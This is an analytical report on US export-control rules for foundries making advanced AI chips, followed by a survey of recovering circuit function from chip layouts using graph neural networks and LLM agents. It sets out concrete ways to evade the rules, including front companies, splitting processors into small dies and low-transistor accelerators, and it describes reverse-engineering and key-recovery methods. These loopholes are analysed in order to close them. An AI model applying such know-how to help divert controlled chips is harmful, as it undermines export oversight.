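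A real chip company that agrees to act as a front, as Sophgo allegedly did, can answer nearly all of the foundry's screening questions truthfully. It has an office full of engineers, licensed design software and audited accounts. It may sell a processor similar to the one it is ordering for somebody else, and it can mix the two in its shipments. It only has to lie about who designed this particular chip, what the chip can do and where it will go. Checking the company more thoroughly won't reveal those lies, so the foundry has to compare the order with the rest of the company's business. It can check whether the new design resembles the company's earlier ones, whether the company hired enough people to develop it, and who has agreed to buy the chip.

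Real companies are harder to use as fronts than shell companies because there are few of them. Anyone can replace an exposed shell within weeks, but a chip company with a decade of products is hard to replace and risks losing access to every advanced foundry. That risk should deter successful companies more than struggling ones, for which a large secret customer might be the best offer available. Foundries would therefore benefit from rechecking established customers whose orders grow while the rest of their business shrinks.

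### Checks after the first order

A customer may be honest when it signs the contract and change later, for example after new owners buy it. Another may place a modest first order to earn the foundry's trust. Some evidence also doesn't exist until the chips are in use.

BIS already requires foundries to file quarterly reports on authorized designers, including the vetting form and the name and quantity of each controlled or presumptively controlled chip they sold. A customer who splits an order between two foundries can keep each part small enough to look normal, but BIS receives both reports and can add up the quantities. The reports don't cover designers on the approved list, but those designers must promptly tell BIS about a change of control or any other important change to their application.

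A foundry can go further by comparing what it ships with what the customer sells. Suppose a customer buys 50,000 working dies a quarter and says it puts each one in a server card priced at $3,000. In a year it should sell 200,000 cards for $600 million. If its audited accounts show revenue of $90 million, it can't have sold more than 30,000 cards, and the other 170,000 dies are in storage or have gone elsewhere. The customer may have a good explanation, such as a delayed product launch, but it should then be able to show the foundry the unsold dies.

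Annual accounts typically appear several months after the year ends, so this comparison could come after more than a year of shipments. Packagers' records can be available sooner. If the contract requires monthly reports of how many dies the packager received and where it sent the finished chips, an honest packager's reports should reveal a missing shipment within weeks. The foundry can also buy the customer's product on the open market and take it apart to check the die. If the die is not the one the foundry has been making, or if no such product is for sale a year after the first delivery, the foundry has a reason to stop shipping.

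## Sorting orders by process node and transistor count

A foundry that knows who its customer is may still not know how fast the customer's chip will be. Some designers lie about it, and the speed is hard to judge from the design file, which contracts often bar the foundry from examining. In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS therefore told foundries to sort orders by two simpler facts, the process node and the number of transistors.

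A customer can't misstate the process node, because the foundry makes the chip on its own machines. The foundry can estimate the number of transistors from the area of the die, but it also has to learn from the packager how many dies the finished product will contain. The number matters because multipliers are made of transistors, so it limits how many multipliers a chip can have, regardless of how the designer describes the chip.

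A high transistor count is weaker evidence of a chip's purpose than a low one. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, while Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, has 54 billion. A foundry that refused every large chip would lose much of its ordinary business, so BIS needed a way to allow the harmless ones.

### The warning sign of October 2023

The warning signs that BIS gave foundries in October 2023 included an order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A foundry that received such an order had to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers didn't resolve the concern, it was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a license.

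By January 2025, BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090. The warning sign did not help foundries judge customers' claims about those chips. Nvidia's L4, a small data-center card from 2023, is an example. Its 294-square-millimeter die has 35.8 billion transistors and works with ordinary graphics memory, so it lacked both features of the warning sign. Yet its TPP is about 1,940 and its performance density is 6.6, which puts it in 3A090.a.

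BIS also didn't say whether to count the transistors in the memory. An 8-gigabyte stack of HBM has almost 69 billion memory cells, each with a transistor, so the warning, read literally, applied to any product with one such stack, no matter how small its processor was.

### A controlled chip unless shown otherwise

Under the foundry rule, a foundry or OSAT must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. "Advanced" covers the 16/14-nanometer node and everything newer, as well as any process with non-planar transistors. BIS defines the node by a 2016 industry roadmap, which makes it harder for a foundry to escape the rule by renaming its process.

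The presumption applies when a foundry or OSAT exports the chip, re-exports it or transfers it to someone else in the same country, as when TSMC sends dies to a local packager. It doesn't apply to anyone else in the supply chain, so a designer that later resells its own chips classifies them by their actual performance.

A warning sign only obliges the foundry to ask questions, and a customer with a good story can answer them. The presumption is stricter because the foundry needs a license unless it has one of three things:

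- a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that BIS has approved or authorized
- the foundry's own count of the transistors in a product it packages itself
- a count from an OSAT that BIS has approved

BIS states that a foundry can't rely on anyone else's claims about the chip. It expected the rule to produce 375 more license applications a year.

### When a designer's statement is enough

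An approved or authorized designer can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or other statement that gives the chip's TPP and performance density and shows that both keep it out of 3A090.a.

BIS started the list of approved designers with 33 companies, most of them American. It considered their record of complying with export controls, their ownership and their history of buying advanced chips, among other things. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country can't join the list, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

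BIS does not vet authorized designers itself. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and neither they nor their ultimate parent may be based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also agree to supply the information that the foundry reports to BIS. BIS said it trusts these designers because their governments have their own export controls and share the American interest in preventing diversion, and because these countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. The second reason is about avoiding disruption rather than the designers' honesty, since the rule would have held up most of the industry's orders if BIS had not trusted them.

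If an authorized designer orders an 800-square-millimeter die with HBM interfaces and presents a datasheet with a low TPP, the foundry may ship it whatever its transistor count. One easy test of the datasheet is to divide the TPP by the performance density, which should give the area of the logic dies. A datasheet with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 4 describes a 500-square-millimeter chip, so if the foundry is making 800 square millimeters, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The test will not catch a designer who adjusts both numbers to match the die's area.

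If a designer states that its chip falls under 3A090.a, the foundry needs a license or a license exception wherever the rules require a license. BIS limited two exceptions for such chips to approved and authorized designers. One of them, for manufacturing outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, remained in effect after the November 2026 amendments, according to Morrison Foerster.

### When the foundry or packager has to count

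Many small designers are neither approved nor authorized. They can still get a chip without a license if the finished package has few enough transistors and a qualifying company confirms the count.

A foundry may confirm the transistor count itself if it packages the chip at a site outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. BIS reasons that the foundry then knows what is in the package and doesn't have to rely on the customer. Otherwise, an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) on BIS's approved list must package the chip and confirm the count. The list began with 24 companies, including the big packaging firms ASE and Amkor. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are also on it.

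In both cases the count must be below a limit that depends on the year of shipment and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Shipment completed in | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No separate limit given |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The higher limits allow for ordinary chips gaining transistors as manufacturing improves. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028, but read literally, the text lowers it to 30 billion for that year. A worse error is in the paragraph that tells foundries to presume a chip is controlled if its transistor count is *below* the limits. BIS's own explanation is correct, but BIS repeated the error when it reprinted the text in February 2025.

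### Working out the count

To get what BIS calls the "approximated transistor count" of a die, the foundry multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. For a package, it adds up the counts for all the logic dies made on advanced processes. Ordinary memory dies are excluded, which had been an open question.

Suppose a die measures 300 square millimeters and the process fits 90 million transistors into each square millimeter, which is close to outside estimates for TSMC's 7-nanometer process. The die then has 300 × 90 million, or 27 billion, transistors. A package with one of these dies is below every limit, but adding a second brings the count to 54 billion, which is above all of them.

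The foundry makes the same wafers whether or not BIS has approved the packager. But if it ships bare dies to an unapproved packager, the presumption stands, even though each die has only 27 billion transistors, because nobody BIS trusts will see how many dies go into the package.

Multiplying area by density usually overestimates the transistor count, because real designs don't fill the silicon as tightly as the process allows. For a 350-square-millimeter die, this method gives 31.5 billion transistors, which is over the limit. The A100, also a 7-nanometer chip, has about 66 million transistors per square millimeter, and at that density the die would have about 23 billion. In such borderline cases, BIS lets the foundry or OSAT estimate the count from the layout file instead. At the A100's density, the package with two 300-square-millimeter dies would still have about 39 billion transistors.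 That is over today's limit, but such a package could pass from 2029 if it has no HBM.

Newer processes fit more transistors into each square millimeter, so smaller dies reach the 30 billion limit. A die with 90 million transistors per square millimeter reaches it at 333 square millimeters, while one with 200 million per square millimeter reaches it at 150 square millimeters, not much bigger than a phone processor.

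A foundry can check a packager's statement against its own delivery records. Suppose the foundry sends 100,000 working dies for a product that should contain one die, and the packager reports 50,000 finished chips. Packaging ruins far fewer than half of dies, so the likely explanations are that each package contains two dies or that the other 50,000 dies went elsewhere. The foundry or BIS could find out which by opening a few packages. This test works only if the packager reports the number of finished chips truthfully.

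### The Huawei die under the rule

TSMC made the 910B die for Sophgo before the foundry rule existed. The simple method multiplies the die's area, 665 square millimeters, by 90 million transistors per square millimeter, which gives about 60 billion transistors. If the die is only as dense as the A100, it has about 44 billion. The actual density isn't public, but both figures are well above 30 billion. The 910C has two of these dies, so its range is about 87 to 120 billion.

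As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorized, and no packager could have honestly reported a transistor count below the limit. So under the rule, TSMC would have needed a license whatever Sophgo told it about the chip's speed. The old warning sign was much weaker, and the 910B, with 44 billion transistors, leaving out the memory, would not have triggered it.

Huawei could have tried to adapt by splitting the processor into two dies of 330 square millimeters, each with 29.7 billion transistors by the simple method. An approved OSAT would object to putting both in one package, but it could clear them in separate packages, which Huawei could then mount side by side on a circuit board. Signals between packages are slower and use more energy than signals within one, so the accelerator would have been worse but still usable.

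Finding a front company in Taiwan would have been simpler. Until the end of 2026, a Taiwanese designer without a Chinese parent qualifies as authorized if it agrees to the reporting, and the foundry can then accept its datasheet for a die of any size. The rule would have stopped Sophgo because Sophgo was openly Chinese, but it relies mostly on the identity checks to stop a front company in an allied country.

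### A fast chip with few transistors

BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limits is an advanced AI chip, but at least one exists. In 2020 Groq, an American company, described an AI chip made on a 14-nanometer process with 26.8 billion transistors and no HBM. It performs about 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, counting multiplication and addition separately, which gives it a TPP of about 6,000. That is well within 3A090.a and higher than the TPP of the A100, which has twice as many transistors.

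Groq achieved this by filling the die with simple arithmetic units and fast memory and leaving out most of what a graphics processor needs. The chip has only 230 megabytes of memory, so running a large language model takes hundreds of chips. The chip is therefore a poor substitute for an A100 in training, which BIS had in mind when it first set its thresholds. But a designer who wanted to evade the rule could follow this published example.

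A chip like Groq's is still legally controlled even if its transistor count is under the limit, and a foundry that knew the chip's real performance would have to treat it as controlled. But a count under the limit would give the foundry no reason to check that performance.

The rising limits will widen this gap. The L4's 35.8 billion transistors exceed the 2027 limit, but a chip with the same count and no HBM could pass in 2029 unless BIS lowers the limit before then.

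### What the quarterly reports contain

BIS made foundries responsible for the quarterly reports on authorized designers because only a few foundries can make these chips, whereas there are many designers and packagers.

A report includes the vetting form, the name and quantity of each chip, the model number if the foundry knows it, the designer's address, and a contact person. The reporting quarters end in January, April, July and October, and reports are due about a month later. The first was due on 31 May 2025.

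BIS doesn't require the report to give the chip's area, transistor count or TPP, or to say who packages it. An official who reads that a small Taiwanese company bought 200,000 units of a product called "NX-7" would have to ask the foundry whether it is a router chip or an accelerator. The report is still useful for spotting a new designer with surprisingly large orders. Adding the die area would easily improve it, since the foundry has already measured every die.

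The reports also arrive late. A foundry may report a 1 May shipment as late as 30 August. If a customer ordered at Sophgo's presumed rate of 25,000 wafers a year and each wafer yielded 60 working dies, it would receive about 500,000 dies in those four months.

BIS apparently doesn't expect the paperwork to involve much investigation. It estimated that the rule would add 1,704 submissions a year under the related license exceptions, and that these would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each.

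### The industry's objections

The trade association SIA requested a list of changes to the rule in March 2025. Its members make or design nearly all American chips, so it had an interest in a lighter rule, but several of its points are about whether the checks can work as written.

SIA first asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, since such chips are far below the limits and unlikely to train AI models. Packaging is again the difficulty, because four dies with 9 billion transistors each make a package with 36 billion. SIA anticipated this and offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as connections for joining one die to another. That would solve the problem, but someone would have to check the layout for those connections, and BIS wrote the rule so that foundries wouldn't depend on such inspections.

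SIA's request about multi-project wafers is easier to grant. Several customers share one set of masks on these wafers to make prototypes cheaply, and each typically receives a few hundred dies. SIA suggested that if BIS wanted some control, it could exempt up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. Even if each of the 600 dies matched the A100, their combined TPP would be about 3 million, well below the 12 million threshold BIS set in November 2026, above which a data center serving Chinese companies needs licensed chips. A die as large as the A100 would hardly fit on shared masks anyway. But SIA's proposed limit applies to each run, so a customer could join another run the next month. An annual limit would be safer.

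SIA also pointed out that an approved OSAT has to confirm the contents of a package before the package exists. The foundry needs the OSAT's statement before it can ship the wafers, but the OSAT can't examine the finished product until it has received them, so it can only confirm what is planned. SIA wanted foundries to be able to ship to approved OSATs without the statement. This seems reasonable, because the presumption also applies to the OSAT when it sends the finished chips on, so someone would still have to count the transistors before the customer gets them. The drawback is that a foundry might make thousands of wafers before anyone notices that the product isn't allowed.

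SIA also asked BIS to leave dummy transistors out of the count. These do nothing in the circuit. Designers and foundries add them to empty areas so that etching and polishing work evenly across the wafer. BIS's instructions for counting from the layout file mention "both active and passive" transistors, which suggests that dummies count, but BIS doesn't define the terms. The count would describe the chip more accurately at the time if it excluded them, but this would also create a loophole. Some filler transistors are there so that engineers can connect them later by changing only the metal layers, so a designer could get a chip approved with several billion idle transistors and connect them in a revision. To catch this, the foundry would have to count again after every revision.

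SIA also noted that BIS would accept test-only companies as approved OSATs, although only the company that assembles a package knows what it contains. The first list already included Ardentec and Doosan Tesna, whose main business is testing. The mistake does little harm as long as the foundry requires a statement from the assembler.

SIA's two remaining requests were narrower. The first was to exempt test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process and gets back after packaging. The second was to extend a company's approval to its subsidiaries, including their packaging plants in arms-embargoed countries if the parent confirms the transistor count. That would go further than what BIS allows foundries, which can't rely on their own packaging in those countries. BIS's later amendment of April 2026 changed only dates, and its summary of the November amendments mentions none of SIA's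 requests.

### Doubts about whether the rule still applied

The foundry rule had a legal weakness because its worldwide reach depended on a different regulation. A foundry that can't overcome the presumption must follow the license requirements for 3A090.a. In January 2025 these applied worldwide because of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published one day before the foundry rule. The AI Diffusion Rule would have divided the world into tiers with different access to AI chips.

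In May 2025 BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The announcement left unclear whether a foundry still needed a license to send a presumed AI chip to an unvetted designer outside China. If the worldwide license requirement no longer applied, the foundry could presume the chip was controlled, find that no license was needed for the destination, and ship it.

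In its February 2025 correction, BIS gave foundries a good reason not to read the rules this way. It wrote that chips under the presumption required a license worldwide from 31 January 2025, while other 3A090.a chips still needed one only for certain groups of countries. This difference suggests that foundries had a separate obligation, but a company that wanted the order could have argued the opposite.

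Moolenaar raised the problem in an August 2026 letter asking BIS to make clear that the foundry rule remained in effect. As far as the House Select Committee on China knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule, so the danger was that one of them would stop. He proposed that BIS either publish guidance confirming the requirement or formally withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries. The committee's press release on the letter, *Moolenaar* (2026), shows how easily people could confuse the two rules. Its background section describes a list of vetted customers as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, although BIS issued the approved lists in the foundry rule.

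### The deadline for designers

Authorized status was supposed to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would keep it only by applying for approval, and for no more than 180 days after applying. As a result, BIS would have vetted every designer whose statements a foundry could accept.

Six days before that deadline, BIS postponed it to 31 December 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) says the extension was meant to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

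The 180 days start when the company applies, which penalizes early applicants. A designer that files on 31 December 2026 is authorized until 29 June 2027, but one that filed on 1 October is authorized only until 30 March. One that filed in June 2026 and is still waiting loses its status as soon as the new deadline passes. If BIS is slow, an honest designer could lose the right to vouch for its own chips and need a transistor count from the foundry or a packager, which won't help if the chip is over that year's limit.

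### The amendments of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement, but kept the presumption for foundries and OSATs. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, treats the withdrawal as a formality after the May 2025 announcement. More important for foundries, a low transistor count no longer helps designers in many countries.

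이 reports that foundries and OSATs can no longer use either kind of count for a designer that is located, or has its ultimate parent, in a listed country. The list covers three groups of countries that the US considers a risk, among them China and Russia. BIS also added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted. For these companies, only a statement from an approved or authorized designer can now overcome the presumption, and most of them can't be authorized because they aren't in an allied country.

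| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | Transistor count below the limit | License |
| Dutch company with a Hong Kong parent, like Larch | Transistor count below the limit | License |
| Singaporean company with no foreign parent | Transistor count below the limit | Approval by BIS, or a license |
| Dutch company with no foreign parent | Its own statement, or a count below the limit | No change |

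For a Chinese designer, the process node alone now determines whether a chip needs a license. A television chip with 2 billion transistors needs one if a foundry makes it at 16 nanometers. This closes the gap that Groq's chip illustrates, and designers can no longer avoid the requirement by splitting a processor into small packages. But it also stops many chips unrelated to AI, which the transistor count was meant to let through.

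BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that want to use advanced factories elsewhere. A Chinese-owned shell company in Southeast Asia could divide an AI chip into parts that each fall below the transistor limit and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. BIS hasn't said how often this has happened.

The honest designers in those countries are mostly small. According to 이, designers without approval were the main users of the packaging exceptions, and six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean, so Korean packagers and Samsung's foundry business stand to lose orders too. A Singaporean startup can still apply for approval, but it has to wait for BIS, which already needed extra time to process applications before the change.

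Chip production takes months, so when TSMC and Samsung suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, their factories must still have held many chips that were legal when ordered but now needed a license. Morrison Foerster mentions a 30-day grace period, but only for certain shipments already on their way. BIS is accepting comments on the amendments until 19 January 2027 and could still change them.

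## Recovering a circuit's function from its layout

The number of transistors on a chip limits how much arithmetic it can do, but doesn't show whether the transistors do arithmetic. To find out, an inspector has to identify the gates from the shapes in the layout, then work out the circuit's function from the gates. A foundry can identify the gates almost automatically. Researchers have worked out the function of many small circuits from their gates, but nobody has publicly done so for a chip as large as an AI accelerator.

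### From shapes to gates

People who start from a finished chip struggle to recover a correct netlist. Dust or uneven etching can hide a wire in the microscope images, and a mistake in removing a layer can destroy the evidence, so they need several copies of the chip. Karadağ and colleagues found that most published work on this deals with the 180 to 28 nanometer generations. Only four papers cover the three-dimensional transistors that came into use around 2012, and none covers the type that began to replace them around 2022.

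The foundry avoids these problems because it already has every shape. It can use the extraction software from layout-versus-schematic checks, which stacks the layers and applies a few rules. For example, a transistor exists wherever a gate shape crosses an active region of silicon, and two wires on different layers connect only where a vertical plug joins them. If the designer used standard cells, the software can skip the individual transistors by recognizing each cell, looking up its function in the library and tracing the wires between cells. Custom cells take more work because the software has to derive their function from their transistors.

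AI agents can now write such software themselves. In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents several small designs to analyze, including a switching circuit of 2,072 cells with eight planted defects. They removed the names from its layout and shuffled the order of the cells. The agent received the circuit's specification and had to write tests that exposed the defects. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol passed in two of four valid runs when it started from the layout and in three of five when it started from the netlist. The median time was 37 minutes from the layout and 25 from the netlist. There were too few runs to compare the pass rates, but extracting the netlist was clearly not the main difficulty.

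### What the netlist leaves out

Chip design discards information at every stage. Synthesis drops most of the names and the grouping of wires into numbers, so the 32 wires that carry a 32-bit number look like 32 unrelated wires. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an open-source program for examining netlists, lists two further losses, the boundaries between modules and the hierarchy that shows which module contains which. An inspector can't always restore the boundaries, because synthesis software often merges gates from neighboring modules to save space.

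A layout can preserve slightly more information than a bare netlist. It shows where each gate is, and placement software tends to put connected gates close together. If the file stores a repeated block as a single named cell, the inspector needs to analyze that block only once.

### Finding an adder among loose gates

Karadağ and colleagues divide netlist analysis into four steps: partitioning, module identification, algorithmic recovery and sensemaking.

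In partitioning, the inspector groups gates that probably belong together. Gates in the same module usually have many wires between them. The inspector can also group registers, the circuits that store bits between clock cycles, by their control wires. The bits of one number are normally stored at the same moment, so their registers share a control wire.

Suppose partitioning has isolated these ten gates, whose wires are labeled with arbitrary letters. An AND gate switches on when both inputs are on, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is.

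| Gate | Type | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AND | p, q | a |
| 2 | XOR | r, s | b |
| 3 | OR | a, c | d |
| 4 | XOR | p, q | e |
| 5 | AND | e, t | c |
| 6 | XOR | b, d | f |
| 7 | AND | r, s | g |
| 8 | XOR | e, t | h |
| 9 | AND | b, d | i |
| 10 | OR | g, i | j |

Module identification means working out what the group does. A circuit that adds two bits needs an XOR gate for the sum and an AND gate for the carry, both with the same inputs. Gates 4 and 1 form such a pair, as do 8 and 5, 2 and 7, and 6 and 9. Gate 4 passes its sum to gates 8 and 5, and gate 3 combines the carries from gates 1 and 5. These five gates therefore add the three bits p, q and t. The other five do the same for r, s and d. Because d is the carry from the first addition, r and s must be worth twice as much as p and q. The inspector can now guess that the circuit adds two 2-bit numbers and an incoming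 carry:

p + q + t + 2(r + s) = h + 2f + 4j

If p, q and r are 1 and the other inputs are 0, the left side is 4. The gates then switch on j and leave h and f off, so the right side is also 4. A computer can try all 32 combinations of the five inputs. An adder for 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁵ combinations, far too many to test, so analysts use software that proves the equation.

A multiplier contains the same pattern many times. In its simplest form, an 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates, one for each pair of input bits, and 56 small adders that combine their outputs. The inspector still has to find out which wire carries which bit. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019), an overview of the field, notes that any comparison with a known circuit requires putting the inputs in the right order, and 16 inputs have about 21 trillion possible orders. Analysts usually avoid this search by counting how many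 outputs each input can affect. In this multiplier, the lowest bit of either number can affect all 16 output bits, while the highest can affect only nine.

Recovering the algorithm also requires working out how the circuit behaves over time. If an adder's output returns to its input through a register, the circuit keeps a running total. If a control circuit clears that register after every 64 multiplications, each total is the sum of 64 products. To find out when the register is cleared, the inspector has to identify the registers that hold the control circuit's state and work out which state follows which. Many published methods rely on these registers forming a small, separate loop. Karadağ and colleagues warn that in real designs the control circuit and the data it controls often merge into one large loop.

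The last step, sensemaking, is deciding what the circuit's sums of products are for, because neural networks, video filters and radios all use them. Karadağ and colleagues found no automated method for this step, only manual analysis by experts.

### Teaching software to label gates

The adder above was easy to find because its gates followed the textbook pattern. Older tools look for such patterns by comparing pieces of the netlist with a library of reference circuits. In *AppGNN*, Bücher, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) note that these tools may miss a circuit that differs from the version in the library. A foundry could assemble a better library than most researchers could, because it supplies many blocks itself and merges others into its customers' layouts, but it would still miss new designs.

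Graph neural networks tolerate more variation. They treat the netlist as a graph in which gates are nodes and wires are the links between them. Each gate starts with a list of numbers that describes its type, how many wires enter and leave it, and what kinds of gates are nearby. The network then updates every gate's list several times:

new list = UPDATE(old list, AGGREGATE(lists of the neighboring gates))

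AGGREGATE might take an average. The network learns the weights in UPDATE from circuits whose gates already have the correct labels. After three rounds, a gate's list reflects everything within three wires of it, and the network uses the list to predict which kind of block the gate belongs to.

The survey *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of this type called GNN-RE. It labeled 99 percent of gates correctly, compared with 81 percent for a simpler classifier that its developers trained without giving each gate access to its neighbors' lists. The circuits were small, however. The collections that Bücher and colleagues took from GNN-RE average between 2,200 and 3,600 gates per circuit.

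Later researchers tried similar networks on less familiar circuits. Bücher and colleagues used approximate adders, which save space by tolerating small errors, as some neural-network hardware does. In *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a network on adders and multipliers whose internal designs differed from those in the training data. They also trained a network on one small open-source processor system and tested it on another. *ReIGNN* (Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo, 2021) and *RELIC-GNN* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) separated the registers that hold a control circuit's state from those that hold data.

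| Source | Test | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alrahis and colleagues | Ordinary arithmetic circuits | 99% |
| Cai and colleagues | Arithmetic circuits with unfamiliar internal designs | 93% |
| Bücher and colleagues | Approximate adders | 53%, or 81% with altered training data |
| Cai and colleagues | An unfamiliar processor system | 63%, or 84% with better training data |
| Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues | Control registers and data registers | 96.5%, averaged over the two types |
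| Pan and colleagues | Control registers and data registers | 88%, averaged over 19 circuits |

The test on an unfamiliar processor system is closest to an inspector's situation. Cai and colleagues had language models write many new versions of the training circuits, and kept those whose gates were arranged most like the originals, even if they contained errors. This raised the share of correct labels from 63 to 84 percent. But the score is only 55 percent when every kind of block counts equally regardless of size, because the network did well on the big blocks and much worse on some of the small ones. That may be good enough to find large arithmetic units, but an inspector could easily miss a small control circuit.

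### A million gates and several billion

Pan and colleagues tested the largest netlist in this group, a circuit for digital signatures with 1,318,598 gates. Their program took up to 16 hours on a desktop computer, while their own versions of two earlier methods failed to finish within 24 hours. Only ten of the circuit's 113,432 registers held the state of a control circuit. The program found all ten but also flagged about 1,700 others, so only about one in 170 of its detections was correct. Its accuracy was still 98.5 percent, but labeling every register as data would have scored over 99.99 percent while finding none of the ten.

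If half of the 54 billion transistors in Nvidia's A100 are in memory arrays and the average gate has six transistors, the chip contains about 4.5 billion gates, 3,400 times as many as the signature circuit. If the time grew in proportion to the number of gates, the same desktop would need about six years, and a hundred of them would need less than a month. In the worst case Pan and colleagues calculate, the time grows with the square of the number of registers, and one desktop would need more than 20,000 years.

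An inspector wouldn't have to analyze every gate separately, though, because the A100's main processing block appears 128 times on the die, and each copy consists of four nearly identical quarters. Even if these blocks contained all the chip's logic, one quarter would have about 9 million gates, only seven times as many as the signature circuit. Logic that appears only once, including much of the control circuitry, is the larger difficulty, because the inspector can't skip it and it has fewer regular patterns for software to recognize.

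Karadağ and colleagues also point out that almost all the algorithms assume an error-free netlist, which people working from microscope images never have. This matters less for a foundry, whose netlist should be nearly perfect. Other researchers can rarely check the results, because only 31 of the 187 papers in the survey came with publicly available code or data. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results of just seven.

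### Language models that rewrite netlists as code

A label such as "multiplier" identifies the kind of block a gate belongs to, but not exactly what the block does. Language models can recover more detail by turning some netlists back into readable code. Gate-Breaker, a tool from 2025, gives a model the whole netlist at once. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, instead divide the netlist into "cones", each containing all the gates that determine the next value of a group of related registers. A separate agent rewrites each cone as compact code. A proof program then checks that the code and the gates always behave alike. If they don't, the agent gets an example of the difference and can try again. Other agents join the pieces and remove repeated logic, and the program checks every change.

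The proof alone doesn't show that the agent understood anything, because an exact copy of the netlist would pass too. Efe and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the gate-level detail has disappeared:

R = 1 − (Boolean operators in the new code) / (Boolean operators in the netlist)

R is the percentage by which the recovered code reduces the netlist's operator count. If a netlist has 1,000 operators and the code has 200, R is 80 percent. Code that only copies the netlist has an R of zero. Efe and colleagues count a recovery as successful if the proof holds and R is above 60 percent.

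The method succeeded at least once in 17 of 21 combinations of a model and a design, while models that received the whole netlist at once succeeded in only six. Cutting the netlist into pieces of similar size without regard to function didn't work, so the gain depended on where the method made its cuts, not just on making the tasks smaller. The largest design that the final version recovered, in one of four attempts, had 4,909 gates. An earlier version recovered a simplified Intel 80386 processor with 20,794 gates in one of two attempts, at a median cost of $25. At the same cost per gate, recovering 4.5 billion gates would cost about $5.5 million, which is in the price range of a set of masks for an advanced chip. Reliability is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the method failed on some circuits of only a few thousand gates, and nobody knows how it would perform on a million.

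A model can also recover a circuit by recalling a public design instead of analyzing the netlist. Given a whole netlist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered a well-known open-source circuit in four of five replies. After Efe and colleagues changed the circuit's behavior in four places, Sonnet failed all five times. The cone method recovered the altered circuit in all three runs, even with a smaller model.

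Zhou and colleagues tried a circuit closer to what a foundry inspector would look for, a small accelerator with about 1,900 gates that computes softmax. Neural networks use this function to turn scores into probabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout. In less than ten minutes, it extracted the netlist, corrected an error it had made in the extraction, identified the main steps of the calculation and wrote code that matched the original in more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. Simulation is weaker evidence than a proof, and this was a single small design, but the test covered nearly the whole process of working out a circuit's function from the shapes in its layout.

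An inspector should be careful about giving an agent the designer's description of a chip, because an agent that relies on it could confirm that the chip does what the designer says without detecting what else it does. In one version of Zhou and colleagues' test, GPT-6.1-sol spent a third of its steps analyzing the netlist. In another, when instructed to treat the circuit as a closed box and build a model from the specification, it spent only 2 percent of its steps on the netlist and passed about as often. Inspectors would also need an arrangement with the AI company, because its safety filter stopped seven of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs on this circuit.

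### Designs that assume the foundry is hostile

Much of the research on protecting chip designs treats the foundry as an adversary that could copy a customer's design, make extra chips to sell, or insert a malicious circuit. The methods meant to prevent this would also make it harder for an honest foundry to inspect a layout.

Rearranging the gates without changing what the circuit does offers little protection. Efe and colleagues recovered the code in 35 of 39 runs on circuits they had disguised this way, and Zhou and colleagues found that it had no clear effect on their agents. Giving cells a misleading appearance can confuse people who photograph a finished chip, but a foundry that makes those cells normally knows what they do. The methods that could hinder an inspection withhold some information from the foundry.

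In **logic locking**, the designer adds gates whose behavior depends on a key withheld from the foundry, then loads the key into protected memory after the chip is made. In the simplest version, an XOR gate combines a signal with one key bit. If the bit is 0, the signal passes through unchanged, and if it is 1, the signal is inverted. A 64-bit key gives the circuit up to 2⁶⁴ possible functions, and the layout doesn't show which one the designer intends.

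Researchers have broken many of these schemes. With a working chip, an attacker can look for inputs on which different keys would give different outputs, then use the chip's actual outputs to eliminate the wrong keys. Alrahis and colleagues report that this attack takes seconds to days, depending on the circuit and the scheme. They also describe neural networks that recover keys from the netlist alone, using traces that design software leaves around the added gates.

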